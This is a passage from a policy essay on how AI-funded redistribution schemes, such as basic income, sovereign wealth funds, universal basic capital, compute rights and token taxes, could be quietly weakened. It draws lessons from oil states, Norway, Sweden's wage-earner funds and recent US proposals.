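The payment worked well at first. The reform directly cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%, according to the Economic Research Forum's *The Wrecking Force of Inflation* (2018). But the government had set the amount too high. The law limited how much the government could collect from higher prices in the first year, so it waited nine months, then collected much of the year's allowance in the last three and paid it out over the same three months. Spread over a full year, the allowance would have come to about $17 a person. The government borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the gap. Then international sanctions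 tightened, the currency fell and inflation passed 40% a year.

Parliament never had to vote to abolish the payment, because the amount stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose:

| Year | What the payment could buy (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 |
| 2011 | 82 |
| 2013 | 47 |
| 2015 | 36 |
| 2017 | 30 |

Open cuts were much harder. In April 2016 parliament passed a law that would have excluded about 24 million people, but the government removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. It planned to remove millions more in 2018, then quietly dropped the plan after unrest in about a hundred cities. Removing people from the list gives them a grievance, whereas inflation reduces the value of everyone's payment a little each month without any official having to approve it. Karshenas and Tabatabai describe the policy as letting the scheme "bleed to death gradually".

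In 2022 the government introduced larger payments that depended on income and left out the richest households. The original 455,000 rials would now be worth only about 31 cents at the exchange rate of 1.46 million rials to the dollar that Michigan Public (2026) reported in January.

The government then repeated much of the experiment. Protests began in December 2025 after the currency collapsed. Officials ended a subsidised exchange rate for importing essential goods and promised compensation, but the change pushed prices up even faster, according to MERIP's *Governing Crisis* (2026). Each person would get 10 million rials a month, about $7, as electronic credit for selected grocery shops (Reuters' *Iran promises reforms as it seeks to quell street protests* (2026)). The credit would last four months and cover only certain goods, according to Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment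 amid economic woes, protests*. A family of four would get about $28 a month, a little over a quarter of the minimum wage.

Ma (2026) reports in *Iran’s $7 monthly payments fail to ease spiraling economic unrest* that the protests appeared to grow anyway. This is consistent with *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020), which finds that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict but sharing a small part can trigger it. The credit has since been losing value. Radio Farda's Persian-language report *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ* says a member of parliament complained that the government had added dozens of goods to the list, in some places even bottled water, without raising the amount.

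Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such transfers must pay for themselves and not depend on the general budget. That is sensible, but it would not have been enough, because the government also let fuel prices fall behind inflation, so the revenue lost value along with the payment. A self-financing scheme needs both its income and its payments to keep up with prices.

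### Citizens' benefits in Kuwait and its neighbours

The Gulf monarchies support their citizens mostly with public jobs, housing, health care and cheap fuel, and occasionally with cash. In 2011, as unrest spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free food rations. About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, many of them the migrant workers described earlier, and they received no such grant.

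Kuwait is a counterexample to "no representation without taxation". Its citizens pay no income tax, yet for much of the time since 1963 they have had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out of office. The ruling family accepted the parliament soon after independence in 1961, when Iraq was claiming the country and the rulers needed support at home.

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament for up to four years, and the benefits continued. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. It said these women could keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights. The revocations showed everyone else that the state could decide who counted as a citizen, a power it could use to end a person's payments entirely instead of reducing them.

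In neighbouring Qatar, citizens elected part of a national council for the first time in 2021. Three years later they voted in a referendum to abolish those elections, by about nine to one according to the official count. It is hard to know how freely people voted in a country without political parties, but the result fits Harrington's fear that comfortable recipients would let democracy wither.

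Some Gulf states have cut benefits when oil prices fell. Saudi Arabia began paying its public employees a monthly cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $267) in 2018. In 2020, as the pandemic cut oil income, it stopped the allowance and tripled its sales tax to 15%. Surveys can also show rulers which cuts people would mind least. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, and their answers showed a clear ranking of priorities.

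| Payment | How recipients lost out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | A veto in 2016, then smaller sums than the formula gives | Elected governor and legislature |
| Iran's cash transfer | Inflation, then exclusion of richer households | Government, mostly by leaving the amount alone |
| Saudi cost-of-living allowance | Cancelled after two and a half years | King's government |
| Kuwait's citizen benefits | Few cuts, but some people lost citizenship and all lost parliament | Emir and his government |

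In these cases, the governments themselves let the payments shrink when money ran short or other needs seemed more urgent. No private producer threatened to stop work unless the government cut the payment. The argument about producers' leverage therefore leaves out the most common way such payments have shrunk.

### Norway before and after oil

When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since becoming independent in 1905. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country also had an effective civil service with little corruption, working courts and newspapers that watched the government. Holden doubts that countries in a very different political and economic position could copy its success.

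Norway created a state oil company in 1972 and a special tax on oil profits in 1975. The tax rate on each extra krone of profit is now 78%. Companies complained, but the oil was under the Norwegian sea and most stayed. In 1990 parliament set up a fund to save the money, and governments now aim to spend no more than about 3% of its value a year on average. Drago and Laine put the fund at over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Spending 3% of that would come to at least $9,000 a person each year. The money goes into the general budget, so Norwegians receive no separate payment that a government could veto.

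Norway's institutions have managed a large fortune well for half a century, which is encouraging, but this does not show whether they would survive if automation meant the country did not need its citizens' labour. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax. They could still put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to pay.

### How far oil resembles AI

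Oil wealth has produced both comfortable and desperately poor populations, so it does not predict that a government living on income from AI would neglect its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the comparison too loosely when it states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to square with Oman's child mortality rate of 9 per 1,000.

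The evidence from oil is also a poor guide to how much a government could collect from AI companies. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and sells for $70. A 78% tax on the profit takes $39 and leaves the company $11, so the company keeps pumping. Suppose also that competition keeps an AI company from charging more than $70 for a service that costs $65 to provide. The same tax raises only $3.90. If AI companies did earn profits like those on oil, it would probably be because customers had few alternatives, which would also give the companies more leverage against the government.

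An AI company can also move ownership of its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country, but an oil field can't be moved. Irwin and colleagues propose a version of the sales-based taxes described earlier, a charge on each unit of text a model processes. A country could therefore tax AI without hosting any AI companies, while only countries with oil can tax wells.

Drago and Laine think AI would be more dangerous politically than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to educate their people for other work, and even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police and clerks. AI keeps improving and could replace those people too. Their replacement is the most important difference, because several of the protections described so far depend on officials who can refuse an order.

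These comparisons suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. By that measure Ireland, which collects more than a quarter of its tax from companies, already looks somewhat like Norway. Ireland remains a healthy democracy, but most Irish adults still work, so a government can come to rely on a few sources of income long before its people lose their economic power.

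Oil states' experience with payments applies better to a basic income than their experience with taxes does. In Iran and Alaska, officials found it easier to let a payment fall behind prices or below the amount set by its formula than to take it away from particular people. This did not depend on oil, so a government that funded a basic income from AI would face the same temptation. A legislator assessing a proposal should therefore ask what happens to the payment if nobody acts for ten years, and whether a single budget vote could reduce it.

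Kuwait's citizens kept their benefits while losing their parliament. A government could likewise pay a basic income in full and on time while removing the recipients' means of defending it, so reliable payment alone is not enough to judge success. Norway's example and Masi and Ricciuti's study both suggest that protections such as courts, elections and public auditors work best if they exist before the money arrives. A government that introduced a basic income during a collapse in wages would have to rely on the ones it already had.

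## Choosing a form of redistribution that is harder to undo

A determined government can undo any form of redistribution, but a budget vote is enough to end some forms, while ending others means taking property from millions of people. Trammell and Ho rank schemes by citizens' control over capital. A legislator who wants a scheme to last can also compare them by who could stop the payments and how someone could weaken them with the least public notice.

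| Scheme | What people receive | Who could stop it | Quietest way to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash from taxes | Legislature | Let it lag behind prices or output |
| Free public services | Health care, housing, perhaps food | Legislature or suppliers | Longer queues, new charges |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash from shares the state owns | Legislature, fund managers or companies' controlling owners | Spend the income on something else |
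| Universal basic capital | Shares in each person's own name | Companies' controlling owners, or a state that seizes the shares | Give no shares to newcomers |
| Rights to computing power | Use of part of a data centre | Operator or legislature | Let the amount lag behind total computing |
| Machines with off switches | Equipment that citizens own and can shut down | A state that removes the switches | Build new machines without them |

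Free services resist inflation better than cash does, because patients can still get the same hip operation after prices double. Governments weaken them in other ways, such as by introducing charges. Britain's National Health Service opened in 1948 without charges, but patients had to pay towards dentures and glasses from 1951 and for prescriptions from 1952. Seeing a doctor is still free. Services also need suppliers, and if one AI company ran a country's medical diagnosis, free health care would give that company bargaining power over the government.

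### Meade's case for spreading ownership

The idea of responding to automation by sharing out property goes back to the British economist James Meade. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he worried that automation would raise output while pushing down wages. A few owners of automated industries would become extremely rich, and many people would work as their servants.

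Meade wanted to change who owned property rather than rely on high minimum wages or heavy taxes on the rich. He thought high minimum wages would protect people who kept their jobs but leave others without work, and that heavy taxes could pay for generous benefits but would discourage work and saving. He proposed to spread ownership partly by taxing gifts and inheritances at rates that rose with the recipient's wealth, which would give the rich a reason to leave money to people who had little. He also wanted the state to own part of the country's capital and pay everyone an equal dividend from it.

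Meade thought property provided security as well as income. Someone with savings can turn down a bad offer and live on them for a while, so they depend less on employers and officials. But this takes a lot of property. A person with $20,000 in shares earns $1,000 a year at a 5% return, and could live for perhaps a year by selling them.

### A tax and a fund that pay the same

Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers earn 30 and owners of capital earn 70. A 30% tax on profits raises 21 for a basic income. A state fund that owns 30% of all shares also receives 21. Private owners keep 49 either way, and at a 5% return their wealth is worth 980.

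If the legislature repeals the tax, which takes one vote, private owners' income rises from 49 to 70 and the value of their shares rises from 980 to 1,400, a gain of 420. If it instead sells the fund's shares at a fair price, the owners pay 420 for shares worth 420 and gain nothing. They therefore have a strong reason to lobby for repeal but little reason to lobby for a fair sale. The sale would also be slow, since 420 is more than four years of the whole economy's output, and a new government could stop it halfway.

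Owners would gain if the government sold public assets cheaply. In 1995 the Russian government, short of money, let a bank's owners acquire 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. Two years later the company was worth about $9 billion on the stock market.

The legislature could also do something easier, and keep the fund but spend its 21 on something else. That takes one vote, as happened in Alaska. If the legislature used the money to cut other taxes that the owners pay, the owners could gain as much as they would from repealing the profits tax.

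A fund therefore protects the wealth behind a payment better than it protects the payment. Protecting the wealth is still useful, because a later legislature can restore the payment with another vote as long as the fund exists. Bringing back a repealed tax, by contrast, would mean taking 420 from owners who had come to see it as theirs.

### When governments have undone ownership

Sweden shows what can happen to a collective fund when a major party opposes it. In 1976 the main union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which large companies would issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits to union-run funds every year. At a 10% return on capital, the funds would have owned half of each company after about 35 years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, after tens of thousands of opponents had marched through Stockholm. A centre-right government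 abolished the funds after taking office in 1991, and much of the money went to research foundations. The funds had never paid individual Swedes anything, so few people had a personal reason to defend them.

In Britain, investment accounts that children already owned proved much safer than the promise of accounts for children born later. The government opened an account for every child born from September 2002, usually with a gift of £250. A new government ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011, but it left the roughly six million existing accounts alone, and their owners collect the money at 18.

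Governments can also take over personal accounts. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension savings worth about $25 billion. From late 2010 Hungary told some three million savers that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all of them gave the accounts up. Both governments offered state pensions in exchange, which made the takeovers easier to defend.

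### Whether owning shares brings control

A shareholder receives dividends even if the company moves abroad, and can vote on what the company does. That is why Trammell and Ho rank funds and personal shares above a basic income in how much control they give people, though they note that some shares carry no vote.

Anthropic's shares illustrate the problem. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes however many there are. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. A trust holds another single share and uses it to elect most of the directors. Class N shares earn the same as Class A but normally have no vote. Anthropic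 warned investors that the public's votes would rarely change the result of a shareholder vote.

A citizens' fund with 30% of the Class A shares would have 15% of the votes. Even a fund that bought all of them would lose any vote in which most of the founders opposed it. If the founders are split, their Class F share votes with the Class A shares, so the fund would have a say. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company until then and the trust to run it afterwards.

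Share structures with more than one class are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had one, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Governments sometimes accept weak shareholder rights too. When the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

If citizens' shares carried no votes, citizens would still own part of the profits, but the controlling owners would decide when to pay them out. If those owners reinvested everything, a citizens' fund could raise cash only by selling shares. A fund that sold 3% of its holding every year would have half of it left after 23 years.

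By 1989 Meade was proposing that the state should own about half of all shares but leave management to others, which he called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". He saw an advantage in giving up control. Ministers could not then use the shares to punish a critic, as the Pentagon tried to do with its contracts. Alternatively, citizens could own the shares and vote them, but individual American investors vote only about 30% of theirs.

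### Computing rights and off switches

In a May 2026 interview, Sam Altman favoured a different kind of stake, through "universal basic compute" or public wealth funds, Knight reports. In 2024, Altman described universal basic compute as a share of computing power that everyone would receive and could use, sell or give away.

The value of a right to computing would depend on how the law defined each person's share. If each person could use enough computing for 100 hours of office work a month and the market price were $1 an hour, the right would be worth $100 a month. If the price fell to 10 cents, it would be worth $10. A right to a fixed fraction of the country's computing would hold its value better. Most people would have to sell their share to buy food, so in practice they would receive something like a dividend. The operator of the data centre could also cut them off, as Anthropic's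 customers discovered in June.

Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and can quickly redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. This would bring back something like the strike, though they concede that it sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous for critical infrastructure.

In the example economy, suppose citizens own switches that can turn off the machines that earn 21. If everyone turned the machines off, output would fall by at least 21, and by much more if the machines included power stations. The strikers would lose their income from the machines, just as striking workers lose their pay. If one citizen in a hundred took part, they could stop only about 0.2 of output, so people would still have to organise.

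The switches would also last only as long as the machines they are built into. AI processors lose value quickly, so companies would soon replace today's stock, and they would prefer new ones that nobody else could turn off. The law would have to require switches in every new machine, and a legislature could repeal it. Criminals or a hostile state might also learn to use the switches, which would give a government a good reason to remove them.

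### What economic models say about the choice

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how the main redistribution schemes affect inequality. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, the machines it runs on will become the scarce input, because people can copy software onto any suitable computer. The share of income going to owners of computing hardware, robots and other physical capital then rises towards 100%, while the shares earned by workers and by AI software fall towards zero. Only policies that redistribute ownership of the machines, or the income from them, keep reducing inequality.

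If a tax on capital funds a basic income and the payment grows with capital income, people's after-tax incomes would be much the same as under universal basic capital. But a basic income needs a rule that raises it, while personal shares keep pace without any further law. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits. If profits in the example grew by 10% a year and the payment by 8%, the payment would fall from 30% of profits to 21% in 20 years without any vote to cut it.

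They also argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because ownership would become concentrated again. Russia's experience supports this. In 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies, and many people quickly sold theirs for cash. But a share that nobody can sell gives less of the security Meade wanted, since its owner cannot draw on it in an emergency.

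Growiec and colleagues discuss another scheme, from a plan by the AI Futures Project. Governments would cap the total amount of computing and the number of robots, auction permits to build them and share out the proceeds. Companies would find this harder to dodge than a tax because they would have to pay before building anything. The payouts would be steadier if permits had to be renewed, since sales of permanent permits would end once companies reached the cap.

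These comparisons assume that each scheme stays in force. Growiec and colleagues did not model politics or details such as market power, so their results are a better guide to what a scheme would achieve than to how long it would last.

#### Whether a basic income would slow automation

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model in which companies automate more than is good even for their own profits, and a basic income does nothing to stop them.

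Suppose one of seven competing companies employs a worker who costs $100 a day. AI can do the job for $30, so the company saves $70 by switching. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the seven companies' products. Their combined sales therefore fall by $35, but the company that switched loses only its one-seventh share, $5.

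Fitting AI into a job also has an extra cost, which is higher for some jobs than for others. Each company will automate every job for which this cost is below $65 a day, but all seven would earn more if they all stopped at $35.

A basic income gives the companies more customers, but it adds the same amount to sales whether or not any particular company automates, so the $65 limit stays the same. A tax on profits shrinks the gains and the costs in equal proportion, so it does not change the decision either. If workers received 30% of all profits, much as they would from the fund in the earlier example, the limit would fall only to about $64. A tax of $30 a day on each automated job would lower it to $35.

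The basic model keeps wages and output fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their profits on these products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relaxed several of these assumptions and found that the gap narrowed in some cases but remained. They caution that their result does not apply to every kind of basic income. Wage insurance, for example, would narrow the gap by replacing more of what displaced workers lose.

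Their model leaves out shareholders' votes. A citizens' fund with votes in all seven companies would want them to stop at $35, because it would bear part of the loss at each one. It would also profit if they all raised their prices, so competition authorities have reason to be wary of it.

If the model is right, a basic income would compensate people for losing their bargaining power without slowing the loss. Helping workers keep that power for longer would require a separate policy.

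### Taxing AI by the token

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use. They call it a token tax because AI companies commonly bill by the token, a small piece of text. With a 10% tax, an AI company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country.

Customers cannot see how many tokens a model has really used, so the cloud companies that run the models would check and report the count. If testing a model from the outside failed, they would assume the average for that kind of model, and as a last resort they would inspect its internal workings. Irwin and colleagues list unsolved technical problems at every stage and present the tax as a subject for research rather than a finished bill.

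Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers' purchases of tokens, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its call centre with AI would therefore pay nothing, so the tax would do little to slow automation. People running an open model on their own computers would also escape the tax because they buy no tokens, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave open.

Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to stop mattering in the long run because AI software will earn a shrinking share of income. This objection applies most to a tax on the software's earnings alone. Irwin and colleagues would tax a percentage of the whole AI bill, which also covers chips and electricity, so their tax could last longer. It would still not reach a family that grew its food with its own robots.

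The amounts look small for now. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that about 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government. If Americans spent $500 billion a year on AI, that would raise $15 billion a year, or about $44 per American.

### What legislators and companies have proposed

The most ambitious proposal in the US Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. AI companies with annual AI sales of at least $200 million would hand half of their shares to a federal fund. Companies that also have other businesses would have to split those off first. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them.

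Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 a person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). But the fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable.

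Paying out $350 billion a year would require the companies to distribute $700 billion, because the fund would own only half of them. American listed companies as a group pay dividends of little more than 1% of their value. If the fund's companies paid 1.2%, each person would get about $250 a year. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, but it has also committed about $800 billion to computing. A 5% dividend on a valuation of $1 trillion would cost it $50 billion a year.

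Sanders wants control as well as income. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he wrote that the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Half the votes would let the government block decisions but not force a company to pay a dividend. At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares would carry only 25% of the votes, unless the tax also applied to the founders' single share.

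The bill would also apply to younger companies once they reached $200 million in sales. A company with $199 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing, and investors in any start-up would expect to lose half of its value if it succeeded.

| Proposal | What people would get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Dividends from half of the largest AI companies | Introduced in June 2026 |
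| President Trump's idea | Possibly "pieces" of AI companies | He said in June that he would meet the companies about it |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A stake in AI growth for every citizen | Company proposal |
| Amodei's suggestions | Basic income from taxes, or universal capital accounts | Essay, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Possibly direct payments to some groups | Holds about 5% of the company |
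| American children's accounts | $1,000 in shares for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |

According to Roll Call, Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, and a supporter would have to introduce it again.

The children's accounts are the closest American law has come to universal basic capital. At a 5% return, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. As in Britain, the scheme can end without anyone losing an account, because Congress only has to decline to cover children born after 2028.

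Anthropic announced its fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board can add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic says it might explore donations to charities or direct payments to particular groups, and that it will not use the shares for lobbying. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American if paid out once. The shares are Class N, and Anthropic owns the fund outright, so recipients could not force it to pay them.

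Trammell and Ho use the term "philanthropic equilibrium" for a world that relies on such gifts, where rich owners keep giving because each values the others' cooperation. They know of no one who proposes depending on it.

### Acting early on an uncertain forecast

American workers could still stop the economy, so they can bargain for lasting rights now, while their grandchildren might not be able to. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Trammell and Ho also expect that the number of politically feasible options may start to shrink at some point. Sanders told reporters that AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents in elections was already hindering his talks with the companies.

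Funds also take a long time to build. At the 5% return in the example, Meidner's method would need about 36 years to give citizens 30% of all shares. If wages collapsed after 15 years, the fund would own only about 14%.

The forecast may still be wrong, or may not come true for several decades. A large levy now could discourage the investment expected to make everyone richer, and it would not raise enough for a generous payment. All the shares in listed American companies are worth a little over two years of national output. A 5% payout on all of them would come to about 11% of output, less than half the cost of a basic income set at 25% of output. Ownership can fund a payment of that size only after income from capital has grown a great deal.

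A smaller fund would be relatively cheap insurance. Growiec and colleagues note that Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies as protection against uncertainty about how AI will develop. If AI takes over most work, the shares should become valuable just as wages fall. Otherwise, the fund will earn less, but people will still have their wages. A government that invested 1% of output a year would own a fund worth about a quarter of a year's output after 20 years, assuming a 5% return and 2% growth. Spreading the money across the whole stock market would protect it if other companies replaced today's AI leaders.

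Legislators could also pass a law that takes effect only if the forecast comes true. For example, once workers' share of business income fell below 45%, companies might have to issue 1% in new shares to citizens every year. Owners could still lobby for repeal as the trigger approached, and by then they would be stronger. But they would have to win a vote to stop the scheme, instead of recipients having to win one to start it.

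### The case for plain cash

Trammell and Ho explain why a government might simply give people money. Recipients could buy bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm, or they could buy no capital and trust that the next payment will come. A parent with a sick child, for example, may have better uses for the money than a tiny stake in a data centre.

They also give three reasons why a government might override that choice. People may save too little. A state can manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals can. Widely spread ownership may also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, much as America's founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect people from an oppressive state. This last reason matters most to the worry about producers. Most of the protection from each person's shares goes to other people, so most people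 would buy too few. But shares protect people in this way only if they carry votes, and where founders keep a majority of the votes, other people can't gain control however much they save.

Cash payments are also easier to run. The state needs a tax, a list of residents and a way to pay them. Nobody has to value private companies, choose fund managers or decide how to vote the shares, so fewer people can divert the money.

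Every form of redistribution, including share ownership, depends on the state continuing to honor it. Courts enforce ownership of shares, but the same legislature that can cut a payment can also rewrite property law. Supporters of ownership reasonably reply that confiscating shares would frighten everyone who owns any. Rich shareholders would have a reason to defend poor ones, whereas few rich people lose anything when a benefit is cut.

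That protection depends on citizens holding the same shares as everyone else. If the law gave them special shares that they could not sell, as Growiec and colleagues recommend, a government could cancel those shares and leave ordinary shareholders alone. The ban on sales would stop ownership from becoming concentrated again, but it would also make citizens' shares easier to confiscate. Legislators could reduce the problem by putting ordinary shares into personal accounts and restricting only withdrawals, as pension schemes often do, though Argentina and Hungary show that this protection is incomplete.

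### Signs that a scheme is weakening

A redistribution scheme can weaken while its payments still arrive on time every month. Most of the early signs are easy to measure if the government publishes the figures.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Fewer payers | The share of revenue that comes from the ten largest taxpayers |
| Payment lagging | The payment divided by output per person, every year |
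| Formula giving way to discretion | Whether the amount now depends on an annual vote |
| New conditions | Means tests, work rules, longer residence requirements, or credit that only certain shops accept |
| Shrinking ownership | The fund's percentage of shares and of votes, counted separately |
| Profits staying inside companies | Dividends as a share of profits |
| Recipients borrowing against future payments | How many people have signed away part of their income |

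One bad year is weak evidence, because recessions and price shocks can move any of these figures. A payment that has fallen behind output for five years in a row is more worrying, especially if the law required it to keep pace. Several signs together are worse than a large change in one. If ten companies come to provide most of the revenue just as the legislature replaces the formula with an annual vote, producers gain leverage and the payment loses the rule that best protected it from them.

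Conditions that apply only to newcomers are the easiest to miss, because no current recipient loses a payment and the children they exclude are too young to vote.
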